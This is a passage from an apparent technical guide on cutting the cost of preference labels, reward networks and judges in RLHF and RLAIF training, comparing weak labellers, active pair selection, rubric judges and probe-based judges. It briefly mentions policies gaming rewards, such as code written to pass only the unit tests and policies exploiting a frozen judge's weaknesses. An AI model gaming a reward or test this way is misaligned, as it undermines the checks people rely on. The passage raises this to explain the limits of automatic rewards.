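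*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, also starts the judge and the policy from the same checkpoint and keeps the judge frozen, so the policy can't improve by copying a stronger model. The judge's prompt includes human annotations of two other answers to the same task as guidance. This allows a smaller labeller, but people still have to annotate answers for every training prompt.

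### Training a weak labeller on a few human labels

A small labeller can be much better if it first learns from some human labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used labellers with only 125 million and 500 million parameters. They trained each one with the Bradley-Terry loss on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, which in effect made it a tiny reward network, then had it label the other 70%.

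Their labellers matched people on only 63–69% of pairs. To limit the damage from wrong labels, Afzali and colleagues weighted each pair by the labeller's confidence. If Δ is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, the weight is

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5\big)$$

A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76 and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10, so a pair that the labeller can barely separate has little influence. This differs slightly from using a soft label, because a soft label of 0.5 still trains the reward network to score the two answers equally, while a weight of zero removes the pair from training.

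The larger policy then trained with DPO on the weighted pairs. Afzali and colleagues compared it with a policy trained on the full human-labelled dataset, using two model families and four datasets. The policy that used 30% of the human labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons. On average it gained 2.4 points with one family and 5.5 with the other. In another test, 20% of the labels was enough to match the full set (70.3% against 69.7%).

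That dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, has about 170,000 pairs. Using only 20% of the labels saves 136,000 labels, or about $41,000 at *AlpacaFarm*'s price of $0.30 each. Training the 125-million-parameter labeller and running it on the remaining pairs costs well under a dollar, assuming 512 tokens per answer.

Policies trained on labels with an error rate of a third surprisingly scored higher than policies trained on the human labels being imitated, and the evaluation may explain part of this. The score measures how often an automatic reward model rates the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's. Each policy had its own SFT model, trained on the answers that its labeller preferred, so a weaker SFT model would make the later gain look bigger. Each result also comes from a single run, with no human judges. The advantage over human labels also shrank as policy size increased. For the Qwen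 models on HH-RLHF, it fell from ten points at 1.5 billion parameters to two points at 14 billion. The method seems to save labels, but the claim that it beats human labels needs a better test.

Human labels can also go into the labeller's prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its labeller models the guidelines written for human annotators and up to eight human-labelled pairs retrieved for each case. Eight fixed examples lowered agreement in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a team should check whether retrieved ones help before spending compute on the longer prompt.

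### Choosing which pairs to label

A model learns very little from most pairs of answers, because the two are nearly the same or the reward network can already rank them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for picking the pair to label. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote an answer. Several small scoring networks, which shared one frozen language model, predicted a score r for each answer, and the spread of their predictions gave an uncertainty s.

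Their DeltaUCB rule picks the two answers j and k with the largest gap that is still plausible:

$$\max_{j \neq k}\; \big(r_j + c\,s_j\big) - \big(r_k - c\,s_k\big)$$

where c sets how much the uncertainty counts. A large model labels that pair, the scoring networks train on the result, and the process moves to the next batch of prompts. The table shows the gain from each rule over the starting model. For policies it is the average over four benchmarks, and for reward networks it is the score on RewardBench 2, a test of how well they rank answers.

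| Rule for picking the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain for a policy (DPO) | Gain for a reward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
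| Always a 32B model's answer over a 0.6B model's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With the gap-based rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, a reduction of at least five-sixths. Reward networks needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of about a third. The second figure is more relevant to the classic pipeline, which trains a reward network.

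The method in the last row needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It worked very well for DPO but gave a poor reward network and did badly with two other direct training methods. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models.

Selecting pairs requires generating more answers. Ten thousand prompts with 30 answers each require 300,000 answers, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. Selection saves 50,000 labels, which would cost $15,000 from crowdworkers at $0.30 each, well above the cost of the extra 180,000 answers. From Qwen-3-32B, the same labels would cost about $28, which is almost certainly less than the extra answers cost, since some of the 30 models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

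In the Google DeepMind report *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) got a large saving from the kind of rule that did badly above. Their system samples 16 answers from the current policy and has 100 small scoring networks predict which of two answers a person would choose. It requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. If half the networks give answer A a 0.9 chance of being chosen and half give it 0.1, a label shows which half is right. If they all give it 0.5, the variance is zero and they would learn little from the label. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the system chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

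With fewer than 20,000 labels, a 9-billion-parameter policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the reward network and the policy after every 64 labels, which helped a lot even when the pairs were chosen at random. The conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' results may arise because their policies trained directly on the selected pairs and so needed pairs with one clearly good answer, whereas Asghari and colleagues' policy learned through a reward network, which benefits from labels for pairs whose ranking is uncertain. Selecting pairs adds little compute in Asghari and colleagues' set-up because the 16 answers are also used as rollouts, and the scoring networks add less than 5% to the reward network's parameters.

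However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices and also determined the win rates. With real labellers, collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would take more than 300 rounds, and the GPUs would be idle while people labelled each batch. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, but this compares their method with an ordinary run on a billion labels, 5,000 times more than the 200,000 in the experiment. The tenfold figure is therefore the better one to use for planning.

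Selecting examples doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues tried four standard selection methods on their TikTok comments, and none was reliably better than picking comments at random. Selection also matters less than it used to because models label more cheaply than people. In this study, 530 human labels cost more than having GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 comments. The task was classification, so the finding about selection methods may not carry over to preference pairs, but the cost comparison does. Careful selection is worth the effort when people, especially experts, supply the labels.

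### Sending only the hard pairs to people

A team can also have a model label most pairs and pay people for the rest. The simplest rule uses information that the team already has: if the labeller changes its choice when the answers swap places, a person decides. The cost per pair is

$$\text{cost} = \text{model price} + \text{share sent to people} \times \text{human price}$$

At the rates in Lee and colleagues' tests, this would send 18% of pairs to people with the large labeller and 56% with the smallest. For 92,000 pairs, with human labels at $0.30 each, human labelling would cost about $5,000 with the large labeller and $15,500 with the smallest. The saving of about $10,500 is more than the extra cost of the better labeller, even at frontier prices.

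This is only arithmetic, and the policy might not improve. Pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so human labels on the hardest pairs may be the noisiest. An expert who rechecked some of Hakimi and colleagues' comments agreed with the crowd on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous, but on only 88% overall.

More elaborate methods learn where human labels help. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how good a reward network would be for different ways of splitting the labelling between people and a model, then picks the best split. Miranda and colleagues tested reward networks and the selection of the best of several answers, but didn't train a policy with DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method collects human labels for selected pairs within a limited budget, uses a model's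 probabilities for the rest and trains a policy on both. It is meant to represent groups of people with different preferences, which is a good reason to keep some human labels even when a model is cheaper.

The option that takes the least compute is to discard the inconsistent pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a project on making text sound more like speech, kept 307 of 382 pairs this way. A first run on 89 pairs took 4.5 minutes of GPU time, and the trained model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons and lost 2. The project did not compare this model with one trained on the unfiltered pairs, so the benefit of filtering is unknown. The same rule would discard more than half the data from a labeller like the smallest PaLM 2.

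Human labels can also come free from users, if a team can tell which users are paying attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two answers from models of different strength. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

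With μ = 0.7, a careful user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while a careless user picks it 50% of the time. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from their history and keep only the labels of attentive users. A few dozen expert labels are enough to estimate μ. But distinguishing careful users from careless ones takes at least 25 choices per user, so the method suits a product with regular users. It would also discard the labels of a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style.

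### Filtering pairs that already exist

Several large preference datasets are free to download, but many of their labels look wrong. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in five of them with an independent reward model. In four of the five, the answer marked as preferred got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. The fifth dataset had fewer disagreements, and it contains only code, where a bad answer is easier to spot.

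They also had Llama-3.3-70B rate each prompt for task, difficulty and quality. They then kept pairs from all five datasets if the prompt was good, the type of task was useful and the reward model also scored the preferred answer higher. Filtering on prompt quality or reward alone didn't work well enough. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and gives better scores on key benchmarks. GPU-hours for this kind of training are roughly proportional to the number of pairs, so they also fall by about 30%.

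That saving is small in dollars. TuluDPO has about 272,000 pairs. At 1,200 tokens per pair, one pass with an 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 15 H100 hours, or $41, so a 30% cut saves $12. Rating the data by having a 70-billion-parameter model read every prompt three times, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $220. A team would need nearly twenty passes to recover that cost, and more if it rated all five datasets. The better reason to filter is that it produces a better model. Djuhera and colleagues have published their ratings along with UltraMix, so other teams can use both without paying for the rating.

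### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a short program can score an answer by comparing a final number with the known solution, running code against unit tests or checking that the output has the required format. This score serves as the reward in the online stage, so no labeller or reward network is needed.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, show how several checks can work together. They wanted a model that reasons in Cantonese, written in Traditional Chinese characters. Checking only the answer wouldn't achieve this. On one translated maths problem, their earlier models all gave the correct answer, 18 dollars, but the smaller ones reasoned in Simplified Chinese. So they multiplied three parts:

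$$R = \text{format} \times \text{task score} \times \text{language and script}$$

The format part of the reward is all or nothing, so a correct answer in the wrong script loses reward. A wrong answer earns none, even if its Cantonese is perfect. If the parts were added together, the policy could earn reward for good Cantonese without solving the problem.

The training worked, but it wasn't cheap:

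| Training stage | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47 GPU-hours | 107 GPU-hours |
| DPO | 14 GPU-hours | 115 GPU-hours |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 441 GPU-hours | 1,256 GPU-hours |

The last stage used 31 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for the smaller model and 11 times as many for the larger one. At $2.74 an hour, the smaller model's run would cost about $1,200, the same as 4,000 crowdworker labels. Free rewards remove the cost of labelling but none of the cost of generating rollouts. In this case the last stage did improve on DPO, which had recovered only part of the ability lost during SFT.

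Checks also cover only some of what people mean by alignment:

| Goal | Possible check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a maths problem | Compare with the known answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right number |
| Working code | Run unit tests | Untested behaviour, and code written to pass only those tests |
| Following instructions on length or format | Count words, parse the output | Whether the content is any good |
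| Answering in a given language | Language detector | Unnatural or rude phrasing |
| Refusing harmful requests | Search for refusal phrases | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Tact, useful advice, honesty about doubt | No dependable check | Nearly everything that matters |

Automatic checks work when a prompt has a right answer that someone knows in advance. They can't measure which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer, which is what preference labels are for. A team training a general assistant will therefore still need labels for some of its prompts, though it can skip labelling those for maths, code and formatting.

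*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) tries to extend label-free rewards by calculating them from token probabilities, with no judging prompt. Such a reward can score any text, but it still reflects the probabilities a model assigns, so it needs to be compared with human choices like any other labeller.

### How to choose a labeller

A small test on a team's own data is more useful than any published agreement figure. It takes four steps:

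1. Draw about 400 pairs from the data that needs labels, and have people label them. At crowdworker prices this costs $120.
2. Run each candidate model on all 400 in both orders, and average the two results.
3. Record its agreement with people, how often it picks the same position twice, and its price per label.
4. Divide the price by the agreement to get the cost per correct label.

The choice of people in the first step affects the result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared judge models with both expert and crowd labels, and every judge agreed more with the crowd, by roughly 5–7 percentage points. A team that wants expert preferences should pay for experts in this step, even though 400 labels at $11 each cost $4,400.

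Cost per correct label also makes bad labellers look better than they are. Flipping a coin costs nothing and gives the right label half the time, but those labels contain no information. Dividing the cost per label by (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a label is correct, instead gives the cost of as much information as one error-free label contains. Generating the answers in each pair and training the reward network on them adds further costs. The next table uses the agreement figures for the three PaLM 2 sizes with made-up prices, and its last column adds $0.0005 per pair for these further costs.

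| Labeller | Agreement | Assumed price per label | Cost per correct label | Cost per error-free equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | $0.0100 | $0.0128 | $0.033 |
| Medium | 73.8% | $0.0010 | $0.0014 | $0.007 |
| Small | 62.7% | $0.0002 | $0.0003 | $0.011 |

The small model uses by far the least compute per correct label. With the correction, the medium model uses the least compute, because the small one needs many more pairs. Disagreement among the people themselves lowers every candidate's score, but it doesn't change the ranking if it is random.

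With 400 pairs, each agreement figure has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to distinguish 78% from 63% but not from 76%. Even with much larger samples, *Whose Gold?* found no clear difference between experts and crowd for one of its judges until the sample was doubled to 2,500 pairs. When two candidates are this close, the one that needs less compute is the sensible choice.

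The correction assumes that errors are random, and reading the pairs where the labeller and the people disagree helps check this. If the labeller chose the longer answer in about half of them, length probably isn't the problem. If it chose the longer answer in 80%, the policy will learn to write long answers, and more labels will only make it learn this more reliably. A different prompt may fix the problem with less compute than a bigger model. Hakimi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 marked 30% of comments as hostile when asked one general question. When asked the same two specific questions as the human annotators, it marked 22%, as they had.

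## The reward network: train one or call a judge during training

A team that trains a reward network collects preferences from its labeller once, then uses the network trained on them to score every rollout. Lee and colleagues note that when a model supplies the labels, training the reward network is a kind of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Their labeller wrote out its reasoning twice for each pair of answers, but the trained reward network scores an answer in a single forward pass.

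A 7-billion-parameter reward network needs 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to score a 1,000-token answer. Scoring 935,000 rollouts of that length, as many as in Lee and colleagues' summarisation run, takes about 9 H100 hours, or $25 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. Training the network on 92,000 pairs of such answers costs $30–$45 for two or three passes. Labels for those pairs would cost about as much as the training if they came from a mid-sized open model, and several hundred times as much if they came from crowdworkers.

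The alternative is to skip the reward network and have a judge score every rollout. Which option uses less compute depends on how large the reward network has to be, how many tokens the judge processes and generates per rollout, and how many runs share the compute used once to build the reward network.

### How large the reward network needs to be

Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward network with their 175-billion-parameter policy, which saved both memory and arithmetic compared with a reward network the size of the policy. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the smaller network takes 96 GB, which fits on two H100s, while training one the size of the policy takes 2.8 terabytes, or 35 H100s. Once frozen, they need 12 GB and 350 GB respectively. Scoring with the smaller network takes under 1% of the online stage's arithmetic, compared with 10% when all four models are the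 size of the policy.

Better training data can make up for a smaller network. *Skywork-Reward-V2* presents eight reward networks with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs. The table compares some of them with the best earlier open reward network. The last column comes from one of the seven benchmarks and covers pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

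| Reward network | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Accuracy when style favours the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (best earlier open network) | 70B | 73.8 | 54.0% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | 54.8% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 70.1% |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 86.5% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter network beats the 70-billion-parameter one on average, though it loses on two of the seven benchmarks. It needs about a fortieth of the arithmetic to score an answer. Switching the starting model from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters adds 6.5 points, more than growing the Qwen3 network from 1.7 to 8 billion does.

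The last column gives a reason not to choose the smallest network by default. When the worse answer has the more appealing style, the 1.7-billion-parameter network is right 59.7% of the time, only a little better than guessing. A policy that produces thousands of rollouts has many chances to find this weakness.

### What the better data cost

The Skywork team collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. They first trained a reward network on a small set that people had checked. They then found the pairs it got wrong and retrieved similar unchecked pairs for language models to label. After eight rounds of this, they had about a million pairs. They filtered the rest automatically, keeping pairs whose labels agreed with the trained networks and sending many of the others to language models.

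In tests on the first round, filtering with language models alone improved the reward network by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the models' prompts added another 0.9 points, and human checking improved on the starting network by 2.3 points.

How the people worked made a big difference too:

| What the annotators had | Gain in benchmark average |
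|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and language models as aids | 3.2 |

Quick human labels gave an eighth of the improvement that careful ones did. Careful labels cost more because checking facts and running code takes time, but a team that chooses labels by the lowest price per pair may get very little improvement from them.

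In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the network. With curated data, an 8-billion-parameter network outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter one after training on only about 290,000 pairs. By the 6N rule, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, training on that many pairs costs about $54. One pass over all 26 million pairs costs about $4,800.

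Raising the batch size from 256 pairs to 10,240 also cut total compute by about 35%, with no change in the final scores. The starting checkpoint matters less. When Lee and colleagues started their summarisation reward networks from the SFT model instead of the original PaLM 2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points with AI labels and fell by 0.6 points with human labels.

Few teams need to repeat the Skywork project, because its networks are free to download. A team that downloads one doesn't have to label data or train a network, but the network's preferences come from other people's data. The team can check whether the network suits its own prompts by using the same 400 human-labelled pairs it uses to choose a labeller. A high benchmark score isn't enough, because in *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s comparison of 31 open reward networks, raising the score on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, from about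 80 to over 90 didn't reliably raise scores on newer benchmarks.

### Direct RLAIF, step by step

A reward network's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy's answers away from those the network was trained on. Lee and colleagues call such a network "stale". Retraining it on fresh comparisons takes time, and Ouyang and colleagues did only a limited amount of it. Most of their comparisons came from SFT policies, and some came from policies trained with PPO.

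Direct RLAIF avoids the retraining by having a general-purpose language model score each rollout. For summaries, it works like this:

1. The policy writes a summary of a Reddit post.
2. The judge receives 50 words of instructions that ask for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), then the post, the summary and the ending "SCORE:".
3. The training software reads the judge's probability for each of the ten possible scores and rescales them to add up to one.
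4. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results.
5. It converts this average to a scale from −1 to 1 and uses it as the reward.

Step 4 in symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y, is

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

The judge can score a summary without writing anything. If it gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, the average is 7.1, which a linear conversion turns into a reward of 0.36. Another summary might get probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same scores, for an average of 7.3. The average distinguishes the two summaries, whereas keeping only the most probable score would give both a 7.

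Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. They compared the result with "same-size RLAIF", in which the same small model labels pairs and a reward network learns from the labels. People judged the summaries:

| Comparison | Win rate | After correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| RLAIF with the large labeller against SFT | 71% | 59% |
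| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |

The 60% in the last row is significantly different from 50%, but correcting for length removes two-fifths of the advantage. The third row is relevant to anyone on a budget because the policy trained with a small judge scoring rollouts directly did at least as well against the SFT model as the policy trained with a reward network on the large model's labels, although nobody compared the two policies head to head.

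Staleness is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Lee and colleagues also suggest that a reward network learns the judge's preferences imperfectly. In addition, the small labeller saw two answers at a time and often chose by position, whereas the direct judge saw only one answer, so it couldn't have this bias. Retraining the reward network on fresh rollouts halfway through training would test the staleness explanation. If the gap stayed the same, one of the other differences would be the more likely cause.

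Keeping the judge up to date with the policy also doesn't make it correct. A frozen judge has weaknesses, and the policy can learn to exploit them, just as it can exploit those of a reward network.

### When a reward network pays for itself

Direct judging skips the one-off work of labelling pairs and training a reward network, so the online stage can start sooner, but it needs a judge call for every rollout. Labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 scoring calls. Judging 935,000 rollouts takes about five times as many.

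The number of training runs at which the two options cost the same is

$$n = \frac{\text{label cost} + \text{reward-training cost}}{\text{rollouts per run} \times \text{extra scoring cost per rollout}}$$

The extra scoring cost is the price of a judge call minus the price of scoring the same rollout with the reward network. Training the network saves money only if the team expects to do more than n runs. If Qwen-3-32B does both the labelling and the judging, for example, n is below one for a run as long as Lee and colleagues', so training the network would save money before the first run ended.

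The answer is the opposite for their own set-up. Their judge was the same size as the reward network and wrote nothing, so the only extra compute per rollout came from reading 50 words of instructions. This small denominator makes n very large, and the reward network may never save as much compute as its training used. Direct judging is commonly thought to use more compute, which is true when the judge is large or writes explanations.

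The count of runs should include failed runs and runs that only test settings, since their rollouts also need scoring, but exclude any run that needs new labels. If the reward network becomes outdated and the team replaces it for every run, the one-off compute is spent again each time, and the network uses less compute than the judge only if n is below one.

The formula leaves out memory and waiting time. A frozen 32-billion-parameter judge takes 64 GB, most of an H100's memory, while a 7-billion-parameter reward network takes 14 GB. A slow judge can also delay the whole job, because the policy can't learn from a rollout until the judge has scored it.

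### Judges that score several criteria

The calls take more compute when the judge follows a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics. The task is to find the mean time between collisions in a gas, given the molecules' most probable velocity. The rubric has seven criteria, including using the right formula, converting the most probable velocity to the average velocity and keeping the units consistent. One answer did everything except the conversion and scored 0.773 out of 1, whereas it would have scored 0 if only the final number had been checked.

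With weights w and criterion scores p between 0 and 1, the reward is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Partial credit helps most early in training, when few answers are completely right and the policy still needs to learn which wrong ones are closer. Several criteria can also reduce random error. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each criterion's score has an independent error with variance τ², the reward's error has variance

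$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If the errors on each criterion are independent, averaging eight equally weighted criteria cuts the variance of the score's error to an eighth of that for a single criterion. Three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 reduce it by a factor of 2.6, rather than 3, because the weights are unequal. Errors that affect every criterion in the same direction, such as a bias toward confident answers, don't average out.

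Bhattarai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 70,000 questions drawn from scientific and technical documents. The policy received only the question, while the judge also received the source passage and a rubric of 5–10 criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, wrote the rubrics before training. The judge was a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, because it had to run at every training step, whereas the rubrics were written only once.

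Each step used 64 questions with 32 answers each, so it needed 2,048 judge calls. Bhattarai and colleagues ran 32 judge workers in parallel, but judging still took most of the elapsed time. If each call used 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, which is a guess, hosted Qwen-3-32B would cost about $1.70 per step, or $1,700 for 1,000 steps.

Bhattarai and colleagues' judge scored each answer against the whole rubric in one call. Xie and colleagues' judges scored one criterion at a time, with an average of 7.5 criteria per answer. Separating the criteria makes each task simpler for a small model, but the judge has to process the question and answer again for every criterion. Putting the criterion at the end of the prompt reduces this repeated processing, because software that caches processed text can then reuse everything before it.

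### Shortening the judge's reasoning

A generative judge spends much of its time writing out its reasoning. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to use a shorter series of vectors instead of that text. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the model's word embeddings and replaces about eight tokens of the original explanation. The judge feeds each vector back into itself, as it would a written token, and then outputs its choice.

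An 8-billion-parameter version of the compressed judge took 64–79 steps per judgement, compared with 582–721 for a judge that was trained on the same data but wrote out its reasoning. Total judging time fell by a factor of 6.1–7.0. With five votes per pair, the compressed judge averaged 69.0% accuracy and the other judge averaged 68.1%.

This judge compares pairs, but the online stage needs a score for each answer. Comparing every pair takes six judgements for four answers and 496 for 32. A sevenfold saving per judgement doesn't make up for needing 496 of them, though a team could compare only some of the pairs. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and speed on fixed sets of answers, so we don't yet know how well a policy would learn from this judge.

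### Reading the verdict from inside a small model

Xie and colleagues removed the writing altogether. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and left its weights frozen. The prompt contains a question, an answer and one criterion, and asks whether the answer satisfies the criterion. As the model processes the last token of the prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe, a very small classifier, takes the hidden state h from one of the later layers and converts it to a probability:

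$$p = \sigma(a \cdot h + b)$$

Training the probe adjusts only the constant b and the vector a, which has one weight for each number in h. Xie and colleagues fitted these values to yes-or-no labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then combined the probabilities for all the criteria using the rubric's weights.

They compared this with two other ways of getting a judgement from the same model. One has the model write its verdict, and the other compares its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. A score of 1 means the judge matched all of GPT-4o's labels.

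| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| "Yes" against "No" | 0.449 | 0.756 |
| Probe | 0.835 | 0.864 |

The small model's written verdicts were too lenient. For example, one question asked how stars release energy, and a criterion required the answer to explain how mass becomes energy. The answer said only that hydrogen fuses into helium. The written verdict passed it on that criterion, while the probe correctly failed it. The model apparently had the information needed to judge the answer but was bad at turning it into a "Yes" or "No".

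The probe needed little data because it has few weights to fit. It scored 0.805 with labelled answers to 100 questions and 0.834 with 1,000. For the training run, Xie and colleagues fitted a new probe to 500 answers with 3,766 criterion labels, which cost about $2.43.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, changing only the judge between runs. By the time they compared the policies, each run had produced 25,600 rollouts, and scoring them takes nearly 200,000 criterion judgements. GPT-4o graded the final policies on 100 held-out questions.

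| Source of the reward | Judge-hours | Elapsed time | Policy's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 0.232 (0.170–0.301) |
| 1.7B probe | 2.33 | 8 h 52 min | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) |
| 8B generative judge | 24.98 | 11 h 12 min | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) |

The judge used 10.7 times as much time as the probe. Its 8-billion-parameter model has 4.7 times as many parameters as the probe's, which explains less than half of the difference. Most of the rest is probably because the probe doesn't have to generate a verdict.

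Removing nearly 23 judge-hours shortened the run by only 2 hours and 20 minutes, or 21%, because judge-hours add up the duration of every call, including calls that run at the same time. Generating rollouts, computing the reference model's probabilities, updating the policy and saving checkpoints took as long as before. Because the calls overlap, multiplying judge-hours by the price of a GPU-hour would overstate the saving. If the run occupied eight H100s, finishing that much earlier would save about $51, which is still about 20 times what the labels cost.

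### How far to trust the probe result

The speed difference is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in policy scores could be, because the two intervals overlap heavily and each judge had only one training run. The policies were probably about equally good.

Even that is less certain because GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final policies. The probe had therefore been trained to match the grader's judgments, while the 8-billion-parameter generative judge had not. A fairer comparison would have trained that judge on GPT-4o's labels too, or had a different model or people grade both policies.

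Some independent evidence suggests that the probe-trained policy improved. In a blind comparison by members of the research team, it beat the policy before reinforcement learning on 72 of 100 questions and lost on 6. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Both tests use the policy before reinforcement learning as the baseline, so they don't show how the probe-trained policy compares with the one trained by the larger judge.

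Larger probes were more accurate on fixed answers but didn't train better policies. The 8-billion-parameter probe had the highest macro-F1 in the experiment, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.506, below the 0.562 from a 0.6-billion-parameter probe. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four rollouts and found that the 8-billion-parameter probe had given every answer a reward above 0.95, with almost no differences within a group. GRPO uses those differences to update the policy, so nearly identical rewards provide almost no training signal. Eight groups is a small sample, but repeating the check takes little compute. Before a long run, a team can score a few hundred rollouts and see whether the rewards for the same prompt vary.

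A probe can also become outdated. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the test set also included answers from two other model families, and a policy that changes a lot during training could cause a similar drop. A probe trained on science criteria also scored lower on medical criteria than one trained on medicine (0.718 compared with 0.782). A new set of labels costs a few dollars, so refitting the probe during a run is affordable, unlike relabelling 92,000 pairs.

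## The online stage: memory, generation time and ways to cut them

A faster judge shortened Xie and colleagues' training run by only a fifth, because generating rollouts and updating the policy took as long as before. Updates need a lot of memory and arithmetic, while generation needs little arithmetic but usually takes most of the online stage's time.

### Memory for four 8-billion-parameter models

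Most recent measurements come from models with about 8 billion parameters. At that size, PPO's policy and critic take 128 GB each, because each trained parameter needs 16 bytes. The frozen reward network and reference model take 16 GB each. The total is 288 GB, which leaves 32 GB free on four H100s.

The free 32 GB has to hold activations and a key-value cache. Activations are each layer's intermediate results, which training keeps until the backward pass has used them. The key-value cache is needed for generation and stores what attention needs from earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't reprocess them for every new token. Besta and colleagues give its size for one answer as 2 × layers × width × length numbers, where the length includes the prompt. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this is about 0.5 GB for 1,000 tokens in 16-bit precision. The free space would hold about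 60 such answers if activations took none of it. Many newer models share these numbers between attention heads, which typically cuts the cache to a quarter of that size.

Removing the critic lowers the total to 160 GB. That exactly fills two H100s, so a team would need a third or have to move some data off the GPUs. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an open-source training framework, keeps Adam's running averages in ordinary computer memory. This frees 64 GB of GPU memory for each 8-billion-parameter model in training, though copying the data back and forth takes time. Storing both frozen models in 8-bit precision would save only 16 GB of the original 288 GB.

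### Arithmetic with and without a critic

By the 2N and 6N rules, PPO needs at least 20N FLOP per rollout token, including 2N for generation. Real systems often add another pass. Generation and training usually run on different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, therefore include a step that recomputes the policy's log-probabilities after generation. With that pass, the work outside generation alone comes to 20N:

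| Work per rollout token | PPO | Without the critic |
|---|---|---|
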